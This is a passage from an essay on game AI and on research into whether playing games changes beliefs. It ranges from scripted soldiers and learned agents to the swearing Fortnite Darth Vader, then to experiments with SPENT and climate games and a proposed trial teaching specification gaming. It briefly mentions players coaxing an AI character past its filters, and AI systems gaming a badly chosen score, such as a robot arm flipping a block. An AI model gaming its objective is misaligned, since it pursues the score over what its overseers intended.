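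The call for reinforcements in *F.E.A.R.* relies on the Eliza effect. Much of the game's other dialogue guards against the Tale-Spin effect by telling players that a soldier has lost sight of them or has nowhere to go. Some games use pictures instead. Game AI Pro, a series of books by game developers, mentions that *Creatures* showed a "puzzled" icon when a creature changed its mind, so that players would know the change was deliberate.

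A chatbot can produce the first two effects at once. Its fluent sentences may persuade people that it understands more than it does, and its answers show little of the computation that produced them. The SimCity effect is harder to achieve because a chatbot has no short list of rules for a user to discover.

### When nobody wrote the behaviour

A few games have long included characters that learn. In *Black & White* (2001), players slap or stroke a giant creature to teach it how to behave. But the best-known learned systems in games are players rather than characters. Straeubig draws this distinction in *Games, AI, and Systems* (2019), separating software that is part of a game for someone else's benefit from software that takes a human player's place.

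AlphaStar, which Google DeepMind built to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*, first imitated recorded human games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. The engineers wrote the training process and rewarded winning, but they didn't write its tactics. Some of these surprised experts, such as building more workers than professionals thought sensible. AlphaStar could also look foolish. In an exhibition game that January, the professional player MaNa kept threatening its base with a small force, and AlphaStar kept marching its army back and forth in response until it lost.

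OpenAI Five learned the team game *Dota 2* almost entirely by playing against itself, for the equivalent of about 45,000 years, and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. It readily spent money on reviving its heroes early in a match, which human teams usually avoided. Milani and colleagues mention that agents of this kind have behaved so unusually that teams mixing them with people did far worse.

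When the castle guard runs away, a programmer can find the rule that made him do it. AlphaStar's programmers had no such rule to read when its army turned back, because its behaviour came from millions of numbers adjusted during training. They could instead test it in other games to see when it did the same thing.

This is one reason studios seldom use learned AI for characters. *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* adds that training takes a lot of computing power and tends to produce players that are nearly optimal rather than believable. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends keeping the handwritten systems and using learned agents to make up for those systems' weaknesses.

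Equally skilled agents can differ widely in how believable they are. In the navigation experiment by Milani and colleagues, judges compared two videos and chose the one that looked more like the way people really move. All the agents reached the target in about twelve seconds, but only the newest could pass for a person. In *Halo*, by contrast, stronger enemies seemed cleverer.

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each mastered one game. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that tests whether a system can cope with unfamiliar ones. The player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. A soldier from *F.E.A.R.* would score zero because it only has actions for its own game. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard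 setup.

### Darth Vader off script

Since 2025, some studios have put language models into characters. In May of that year, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who could hold spoken conversations with players. A Google language model produced his words, and another company's software turned them into speech in the voice of the late James Earl Jones, with his family's permission. Within hours, players got him to swear. In one widely shared clip, he repeated a player's obscenity to scold her for it. This fit the character, but Epic didn't want him to swear and released a fix within about half an hour.

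If a soldier in *F.E.A.R.* had said something offensive, Orkin's team could have deleted the recording. Vader's reply was unscripted, so Epic could only make replies like it less likely or block them. Players could then look for wording the fix didn't cover, much as they look for exploits after a patch.

In *Where Winds Meet*, a Chinese martial arts game released worldwide in November 2025, players befriend some characters by chatting with them. Players soon found that they could often succeed by repeating the end of a character's last sentence as a question. The chatbot Eliza had replied to people in much the same way sixty years earlier.

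### What players say about AI in games

Many players like the idea of such characters. In *It depends on where AI is used* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 310 people explained why they would accept or reject AI in eight roles. The explanations about AI-driven characters were mostly favourable, with 65% mentioning immersion and 36% a richer or more personal experience. Only 5% mentioned acting out of character, 4% illogical behaviour and 4% a lack of emotion. People were more worried about AI that reviews players' reports of bad behaviour, where 26% mentioned missed offences or wrong judgements.

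Hsu and colleagues recruited respondents through Chinese social media and discarded answers that accepted or rejected a use without giving a reason. The respondents were 22 years old on average. The percentages therefore describe the reasons of young people who explained their answers, and shouldn't be read as a measure of overall support.

Reviews of games on sale are less favourable to generative AI. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) analysed 508,192 reviews from Steam, the largest shop for computer games. It compared games whose developers disclosed using generative AI with games that use *procedural generation*, an older technique in which handwritten algorithms create levels or worlds. Players recommended the AI games less often and wrote about them more negatively. In a closer reading of 600 reviews that mentioned AI, Bazzaz and Cooper found that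 players took its use as a sign that the developer had put little effort into the game.

The AI games may also have been worse for other reasons. They were cheaper on average, and more than twice as many were casual games. Half of their reviewers had played for less than two and a half hours, compared with about six hours for the other games. Bazzaz and Cooper also chose mostly negative reviews for the closer reading, because these tend to contain more detail.

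The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hsu and colleagues asked about uses of AI in general, whereas the Steam reviewers were judging particular products. Most of those products probably had no talking AI character like Vader. Bazzaz and Cooper cite an earlier analysis of developers' disclosures, in which the most common uses were voices, artwork, translation and help with development. A reviewer who complains about a lazily generated picture is criticizing the developer, so we can't infer from the complaint what they think a machine might want.

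### Do players expect real AI to follow a script?

None of these studies asked players how they think AI works, so there is no direct evidence that the phrase "game AI" misleads anyone, but the worry is reasonable. Cook (2021) argues in *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* that games are one of the few places where people can meet and learn about AI in a controlled way. He cites a British government survey in which only one person in ten claimed to know a lot about AI. If people do learn about AI from games, most of the AI they meet there is a list of priorities. They could conclude that a machine follows only rules that somebody wrote, and that whoever wrote a bad rule can find and delete it.

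But Cook was writing before chatbots became common, and many players have now used one. The people who rushed to make Vader swear evidently didn't think he was reading from a script. Some of Hsu and colleagues' respondents worried about unstable or illogical characters, which suggests they expected AI to be less predictable than the characters they were used to. Steam's players also distinguish procedural generation from generative AI, although both are software that makes parts of a game. Most of these people are keen players, and occasional players may not make such distinctions.

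Developers have mostly recorded the opposite mistake, in which people see a mind where there is only a script. Eliza's users thought that a text trick understood them, and the player on the forum thought that soldiers were obeying each other's orders. Those experiences probably wouldn't lead them to expect too little of a real AI. Players who find out how the trick works may be more likely to underestimate it. Someone who learns that the call for reinforcements was a bluff could decide that all AI is bluff, which is true of Eliza but not of a system that can work out the rules of a game it has never seen.

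## Experiments on whether playing changes beliefs

A player who notices that the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* only seem intelligent, and decides that the same is true of all AI, has applied a belief from a game to the real world. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether games change beliefs in this way, mostly using games about subjects such as poverty, migration and climate change. *Video games and attitude change* (Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues, 2023) pooled the results for games that tell a story and found that playing them shifts people's attitudes to the game's subject, though usually not by much.

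They expressed the shift as *g*, which compares the gap between two groups with the ordinary spread of scores inside them:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

M₁ is the players' average score, M₂ is the comparison group's average, s is the standard deviation within the groups, and N is the total number of people. The last factor corrects a slight overestimate in small samples. With 200 people, it makes almost no difference. Dividing by s lets researchers combine studies that used different questionnaires.

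The effect size, g, was 0.24 across 101 results for explicit attitudes, which people report themselves. It was 0.36 across 18 results for implicit attitudes, which psychologists infer from measures such as how quickly people pair words. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.24 means the average player scored higher than about 59% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the game had no effect.

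Kolek and colleagues rated half of the studies at high risk of bias because weaknesses in how researchers ran them could have distorted the results. They found little sign that journals had published only the successes. Implicit attitudes changed more when people played for longer and when the game gave them meaningful feedback. But researchers can't tell from an average like this whether a film on the same subject would have worked just as well. To find out, they need to compare players with people who watch a film.

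### Playing *SPENT* and watching it

*SPENT* is a free online game that an advertising agency made in 2011 to promote empathy with the poor. The player is an unemployed single parent who has $1,000 and must get through thirty days. If the car breaks down, paying for the repair may leave too little for the rent, while taking the bus may make the player late for work often enough to lose the job.

Roussos and Dovidio (2016), in *Playing below the poverty line*, had 227 American adults play *SPENT*, watch a recording of someone playing it, or play an unrelated game about natural disasters. They suspected that playing might backfire, because a game gives its player choices and the player might conclude that poor people could escape poverty through their own choices. The table shows average scores, adjusted for age, gender, income and political views.

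| Measure | Played *SPENT* | Watched *SPENT* | Played the other game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in control of events in the game (1–6) | 3.42 | 2.53 | not asked |
| Empathic concern (1–5) | 2.98 | 3.49 | 2.48 |
| Belief that poor people control their poverty (1–6) | 3.01 | 2.86 | 3.21 |
| Warmth towards the poor (1–50) | 34.3 | 36.4 | 32.4 |
| Support for anti-poverty policies (1–6) | 4.44 | 4.72 | 4.18 |

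Both *SPENT* groups felt more empathy than the comparison group, but only the watchers differed significantly from it on the last three measures. Roussos and Dovidio concluded that watching the game, but not playing it, had improved attitudes to the poor.

The table suggests a less dramatic reading, because on all four measures compared across groups, the players' average is about halfway between the other two. Playing raised warmth by 1.9 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, which is close to the average that Kolek and colleagues found. An experiment of this size will usually miss an effect that small. Roussos and Dovidio also didn't test players directly against watchers on warmth, and the gap of about two points could easily be chance. They left out everyone who had seen one of the four recordings, because it was shorter than the others and changed people less. Leaving those people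 out makes watching look more effective.

Their explanation is also weakly supported. Players felt more in control than watchers, but they believed slightly less strongly than the comparison group that poor people control their poverty. Support for the explanation comes from a second experiment, in which 47 undergraduates played either *SPENT* or a game about recycling. Among students who doubted that society rewards merit, those who played *SPENT* blamed the poor more and felt about 1.5 points colder towards them on an eleven-point scale. This result comes from part of a very small sample, and nobody in this experiment watched the game instead of playing it.

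The idea still deserves a better test because it could apply to games about AI. A player who can always prevent disaster in a game might come to think that the people who run real AI systems always can too.

### The effect after five months

Later experiments found that *SPENT* does change players' views. In *Shifting attributions for poverty motivates opposition to inequality and enhances egalitarianism*, Piff, Wiwad and four colleagues (2020) asked about different beliefs, namely why people are poor and whether large income differences are acceptable. They first compared *SPENT* with a computer version of Monopoly in 164 people. *SPENT* players blamed poverty more on circumstances and tolerated inequality less. But Monopoly rewards a player for bankrupting everyone else, so it might have shifted its players' views in the opposite direction.

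They therefore registered their predictions in advance and ran a larger experiment with 611 people, in which the comparison group played no game. They report the gaps as *d*, which is almost the same as *g* but without the correction for small samples.

| When they asked | People who answered | Drop in support for inequality (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 610 | 0.20 |
| One day later | 555 | 0.22 |
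| About five months later | 109 | 0.48 |

Five months after ten minutes of play, the gap between the groups was 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, more than twice the immediate gap of 0.18. Such an increase would be surprising, and the effect may not have grown at all, since the margin of error runs from 0.10 to 0.78 and includes the immediate gap. The five-month survey was also unplanned, and only 18% of the original participants answered it. The day-later result is much more secure, since 91% of people answered.

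The immediate effect, 0.20, is also about the size of the change in warmth in Roussos and Dovidio's first experiment. The studies measured different attitudes, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, much of the disagreement over *SPENT* may have arisen because only one team had enough participants to detect a small effect.

Changing people's views doesn't necessarily change what they do. Hernández-Ramos, Bachen and Raphael (2019), in *Experiencing poverty in an online simulation*, compared *SPENT* with a control game. *SPENT*'s players were more supportive of policies to help the poor and gave marginally more to charity, but they were less likely to sign a petition for a higher minimum wage. None of these later experiments included people who watched the game, so only the first experiment supports the claim that watching *SPENT* works better than playing it.

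### Games against films and text

*Play to Win Over* (2018) describes an online experiment about forced labour in the cotton fields of Uzbekistan. It compared people who played *My Cotton Picking Life*, in which the player clicks repeatedly to pick cotton, with people who watched a campaign video on YouTube. The experiment measured three attitudes among its 237 participants before and after, and the game had a clear advantage on one of them, people's view of how heavy the work was.

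One would expect the game to affect this attitude, because playing a tedious game makes people feel some of the tedium, whereas a film can only show them a tired child. However, people who recognized that the game was meant to persuade them changed more than those who didn't. They may have thought harder about its message, or they may have worked out which answers the researchers wanted.

A larger experiment took place in Colombia, where many people resent the arrival of Venezuelan migrants. Rodríguez Chatruc and Rozo (2021), in *In Someone Else’s Shoes*, put Colombians into a game group, a video group or a group that only answered the survey. Of the 897 people who turned up, some didn't finish, and the final groups contained 831. In the game, the player is Mile Rodríguez, a Venezuelan mother who must decide where in Colombia to take her family. She gets letters and voice messages from home,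 and her life in Colombia depends on the city she chooses. The video is a documentary about migrants crossing the border on foot, some of whom sleep on freezing streets.

Afterwards, everyone received a small sum that they could keep or share with two charities. In the comparison group, 67% gave something to the charity for Venezuelan migrants. The figure was about 11 percentage points higher in both of the other groups. Because the money was real, the donations are stronger evidence than another questionnaire would be.

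Only the game increased people's agreement that Venezuelan migrants can be trusted, by 0.29 standard deviations. For this result the researchers did compare the game directly with the video, and the difference was significant (p = 0.033). But people spent an average of 29 minutes on the game, and the video lasts less than seven. The game also follows one family closely, whereas the video moves between many people. Reading about Mile in a novel for half an hour might have built as much trust.

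Comparisons with text also have problems. Beck, Lakkaraju and Rai (2017), in *Small Is Big*, gave people the same facts about solar panels and saving energy either as a trivia game or as written messages. The game did more to change the attitudes and intentions that lead people to install panels. But the researchers tested the two formats on separate samples, so the players may have differed from the readers in other ways. The game also asked one question at a time over two weeks, while the readers got everything in one or two messages. Two messages worked better than one, which suggests that spreading the facts out helps even without a game.

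### Strong feelings and unchanged beliefs

Two large experiments on climate change found that a game can arouse a great deal of emotion without changing what people believe. For *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* (2025), Muradova and Beauvais wrote a branching text game set about a hundred years from now. The player lives through fires, floods, drought, erosion and food shortages, and makes decisions in each. The experiments had 1,738 participants in Britain and 1,290 in the United States. The comparison groups played a branching fantasy about a hero who fights winged beasts, so both groups made choices in a story and only the subject differed.

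Players of the climate game felt much more empathy than players of the fantasy game, by 1.06 standard deviations in Britain and 0.72 in America. They also felt sadder and more helpless. But the two groups were about the same in their beliefs about climate change, their support for policies and their willingness to sign a petition. There was some sign that the climate players were more willing to discuss the subject.

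One reason might be that most people already believed in climate change. The British fantasy players averaged 4.31 out of 5 when asked whether the climate is changing, which left little room for an increase. But they averaged only 2.76 when asked how much it would harm them personally, and the climate game didn't significantly raise that score either.

The game's design may also have mattered, because every path ends badly. Muradova and Beauvais suspect that this made people feel nothing could be done, though they didn't test it. Without a good ending, the experiment also doesn't test whether branching helps people see how events could have gone differently. A game with the same disasters and one good ending would be a useful comparison.

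The result suggests that a game can make players feel guilty or afraid without changing their beliefs. Somebody who is horrified by what they did in *Spec Ops* may still have the same opinions about war the next day. A game about a dangerous machine could likewise frighten its players without changing what they think such a machine would do.

### Understanding a system

These experiments mostly measured *attitudes*, meaning what people favour, fear or trust. A player of the dam game, in which a computer earns points for power and none for villagers, might change in attitude by becoming more worried about AI. They might instead gain *knowledge*, such as being able to explain why the computer let the village die. Or they might show *transfer* by applying what they learned to a new problem, such as predicting what the robot arm would do with its Lego block. Only knowledge or transfer would support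 the claim that play builds an understanding of optimization, because somebody can become more worried without learning anything.

People can play a simulation of a simple system for an hour and still misunderstand the system. The classic example is the beer game, a classroom exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week they ship beer to the player below them and order more from the player above, but orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Running out of beer costs more than storing it. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from early in the game until the end.

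If the shopkeeper keeps ordering four cases for a while after the change, stocks fall by four cases a week, and the shopkeeper then orders extra. The delay means nothing extra arrives for several weeks, so the shopkeeper orders more again. The wholesaler sees a surge in orders and orders extra from the distributor. By the time the brewery has expanded, far more beer is on its way than anyone needs, and everybody stops ordering. The management researcher John Sterman reported in 1989 that teams' costs averaged about ten times the lowest possible. He traced this mainly to players forgetting about beer they had ordered but not yet received.

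Players of the beer game tend to blame customers for swings in orders that the players themselves caused. When asked to sketch how customer demand had changed, most drew it rising and falling like a wave, and they usually discovered their mistake only when the teacher showed them the real figures. The game is a good lesson, but much of the learning seems to come from the discussion afterwards. A player of an AI game who gets no such discussion could easily blame a disaster on a malicious machine when the cause was the score.

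In World Climate, a role-playing exercise that Sterman helped to develop, participants act as national delegations and promise cuts in emissions. A computer simulation then calculates the resulting temperature. The first promises usually fall short, so the delegations negotiate again. In a 2018 study of more than 2,000 participants, people knew more about climate change afterwards and felt more urgency about it. But the study had no comparison group, and participants also heard a briefing and discussed the exercise, so a good lecture with the same simulation might have taught them as much.

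### Training people's judgement

American intelligence agencies funded a more careful comparison because they wanted analysts to make fewer predictable mistakes. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared games with instructional videos on the same six biases, three in each of two experiments. One was *confirmation bias*, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what you already think. For instance, someone checking their guess that a stranger is outgoing might ask only about parties, even though asking about evenings alone could prove them wrong.

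In one of the games, the player is an amateur detective looking for a missing neighbour, and has to make decisions where these mistakes are easy to make. After each level, experts explain the biases, the game scores how biased the player's decisions were, and the player practises on new problems. The videos explain the biases and give examples, but can't score viewers' own decisions.

City, University of London, where one of the researchers worked, summarizes how much each method reduced the biases. The later tests took place two or three months after the training.

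| Training | Right afterwards | Two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 25% | 19% |

Both the games and the videos reduced bias, even on kinds of problem that the training hadn't covered. The games did better in both experiments, though their advantage was much smaller in the second. But the games took about an hour and the videos about half an hour, and only the games gave people feedback on their own mistakes. Morewedge and colleagues think the feedback and practice explain the difference. That would fit the experiments on exponential growth, where people who saw the right answer after each forecast made much better forecasts. A video that stopped to ask viewers a question and marked their answers might close some of the gap.

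*Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020) tested how much depends on acting by having some people watch others play the game from the second experiment. Each watcher's computer was linked to a player's, so the watcher saw and heard everything on the player's screen as it happened, including the expert explanations and the player's feedback. The two could not talk to each other. A third group watched the half-hour video, and a fourth took a five-minute break. The final groups contained 277 people in all.

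Yoon and colleagues found that watching others be trained reduced people's biases more than taking the tests twice. Across their three experiments, watching could be as effective as being given information. The two later experiments taught people to make better use of advice, and there the two methods worked better together than separately. So people can improve their own reasoning by watching a stranger make mistakes and get corrected. This is evidence that people can learn without holding the controls, but it leaves open whether the person holding them learns more.

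### From the game to a new problem

All of these people knew they were taking a test. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the training carried over when nobody had reminded people of it. Business students in Paris signed up for sessions with the detective game. In a separate course, they decided whether a motor-racing team should enter a race when its engine might fail. The case resembles the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The payoffs favour racing, and a graph of past engine failures looks inconclusive. A student who also checks a second graph, of races without failures, can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold.

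Of the students who had already played the game, 59% chose to race, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. The gap seemed to last, since students who had played more than six weeks earlier did about as well as those who had played within the past eleven days. The result is impressive because the game, a detective story about fraud, has little in common with a decision about motor racing except the reasoning.

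But the 290 students weren't randomly assigned. Whether they had played before the case depended on which session they signed up for, and 22 of the untrained students had signed up but never came. The students who had played also scored higher on a short test of careful thinking. They may have been more careful to begin with, or the game may have made them so. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for the test scores and also compared students who played just before the case with those who played just after it, and the difference remained. They didn't give anyone the video, so they couldn't show that playing transfers better than watching.

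The game also had experts who named confirmation bias, explained it and told players how to avoid it. *Universal Paperclips* has no expert to explain what an objective leaves out. Players who work this out alone may remember it better, but many may never do so.

### Games about AI

The evidence about AI games is much thinner. Neither the designers of *Intelligence Rising* nor the researchers who studied drones in military games compared players' beliefs with those of similar people who hadn't played.

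Games that teach *AI literacy*, an understanding of what AI systems do and how to use them, come closer. Ma, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy through Reflections on Prompts*, built a three-player party game called *ImaginAItion*. Everyone sees a picture and tries to get an image generator to reproduce it with as few words as possible. The players then vote for the closest copy, and whoever wrote the longest description loses a point.

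Players therefore have to guess what the generator will fill in by itself. They learn that "CEO" alone tends to produce a middle-aged white man. If they ask for a horse riding an astronaut, they usually get an astronaut riding a horse, because the generator falls back on what was common in its training data. Thirty adults answered seven questions about these tendencies before and after playing six rounds. The share of accurate answers rose from 38% to 73%, and about 6% of answers got worse.

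This is a large improvement, and the game is about learned AI rather than a script. Its lesson is also related to specification gaming, because a person who types "CEO" leaves something out of the instruction, and the image generator fills the gap in a way they may not have wanted. But a generator that defaults to a stereotype isn't searching for a way to raise a score, so a player could fully understand the game's lesson and still not know why the robot arm flipped its block.

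The study also had no comparison group, so people may have done better because they had seen the same kinds of question an hour earlier, talked to friends, or spent an hour with an image generator. The questions covered the habits the game had demonstrated, so they measured knowledge more than transfer.

### A trial about optimizers

None of the experiments described here asked people to predict what a machine with a badly chosen score would do. Researchers could test this with the dam game, which is short and has rules that fit on one page. People would play it three times with different scores. The villagers would be worth nothing in one round and half a point each in another, and in the third they would maintain the turbines. The researchers would randomly assign people to four groups.

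| Group | What they do |
|---|---|
| Play | Read the rules and play all three rounds |
| Watch | Read the rules and watch one player's screen live |
| Read | Read the rules and a written account of one player's rounds |
| Comparison | Play a number puzzle for the same length of time |

If each watcher and each reader were matched to a particular player, all three would encounter the same events, including the same mistakes. The groups should also spend the same amount of time, to avoid the problem with the Colombian experiment. Since reading is faster than playing, readers could read the account twice or pause between turns to think about the next one.

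Everyone would then get new problems without being told that they had anything to do with the dam:

- A robot arm earns a reward for the height of the bottom of a red block. What will it do with the block?
- A game character earns points for approaching a target and reaching it, and loses points for delay and death. How will it move?
- A computer runs a dam for points, but the water reaches the village after passing through the turbines. What will happen to the villagers?

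The correct answer to the last problem is that they will be fine. Without a problem like this, someone who had only learned to expect the worst from machines would seem to understand them. The researchers should also ask how worried people are about AI, but score that separately. Whoever marks the written answers shouldn't know which group each answer came from.

Some people may have learned more than they can put into words, as in the experiment with the fan and the ball on elastic bands. So the trial should also include a new game, with a different setting but the same kind of gap in its score, and count how many turns people need to find the best strategy. But the new game would favour the group that had practised playing, so it shouldn't replace the written problems. A second test two months later would show whether any of the learning lasted.

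The trial would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual standard of significance, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group. That is about 280 people per group for an effect of 0.24, the average for explicit attitudes, and 400 for an effect of 0.2, or 1,600 across the four groups. Muradova and Beauvais recruited more than 1,600 people in Britain alone, so a trial of that size is feasible. But the difference between playing and watching is likely to be smaller than that between playing and doing something unrelated. If it were 0.1, each group would need 1,600 people.

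If players did better than watchers, the most likely reason would be that players took the actions themselves. If players and watchers did equally well and both beat the readers, seeing the system respond would matter more than controlling it. If all three groups did equally well and beat the comparison group, a written account would be enough to teach this lesson.

The matched groups would isolate the effect of acting, but they would make film and prose look weaker than they are, because a recording of somebody playing the dam game is a poor substitute for a film like *WarGames*, and a list of turns is a poor substitute for a novel like *Crystal Society*. The researchers should therefore add a fifth group that reads the best short story they can commission about the same machine. The story's author should know about the trial and want the story to outperform the game.
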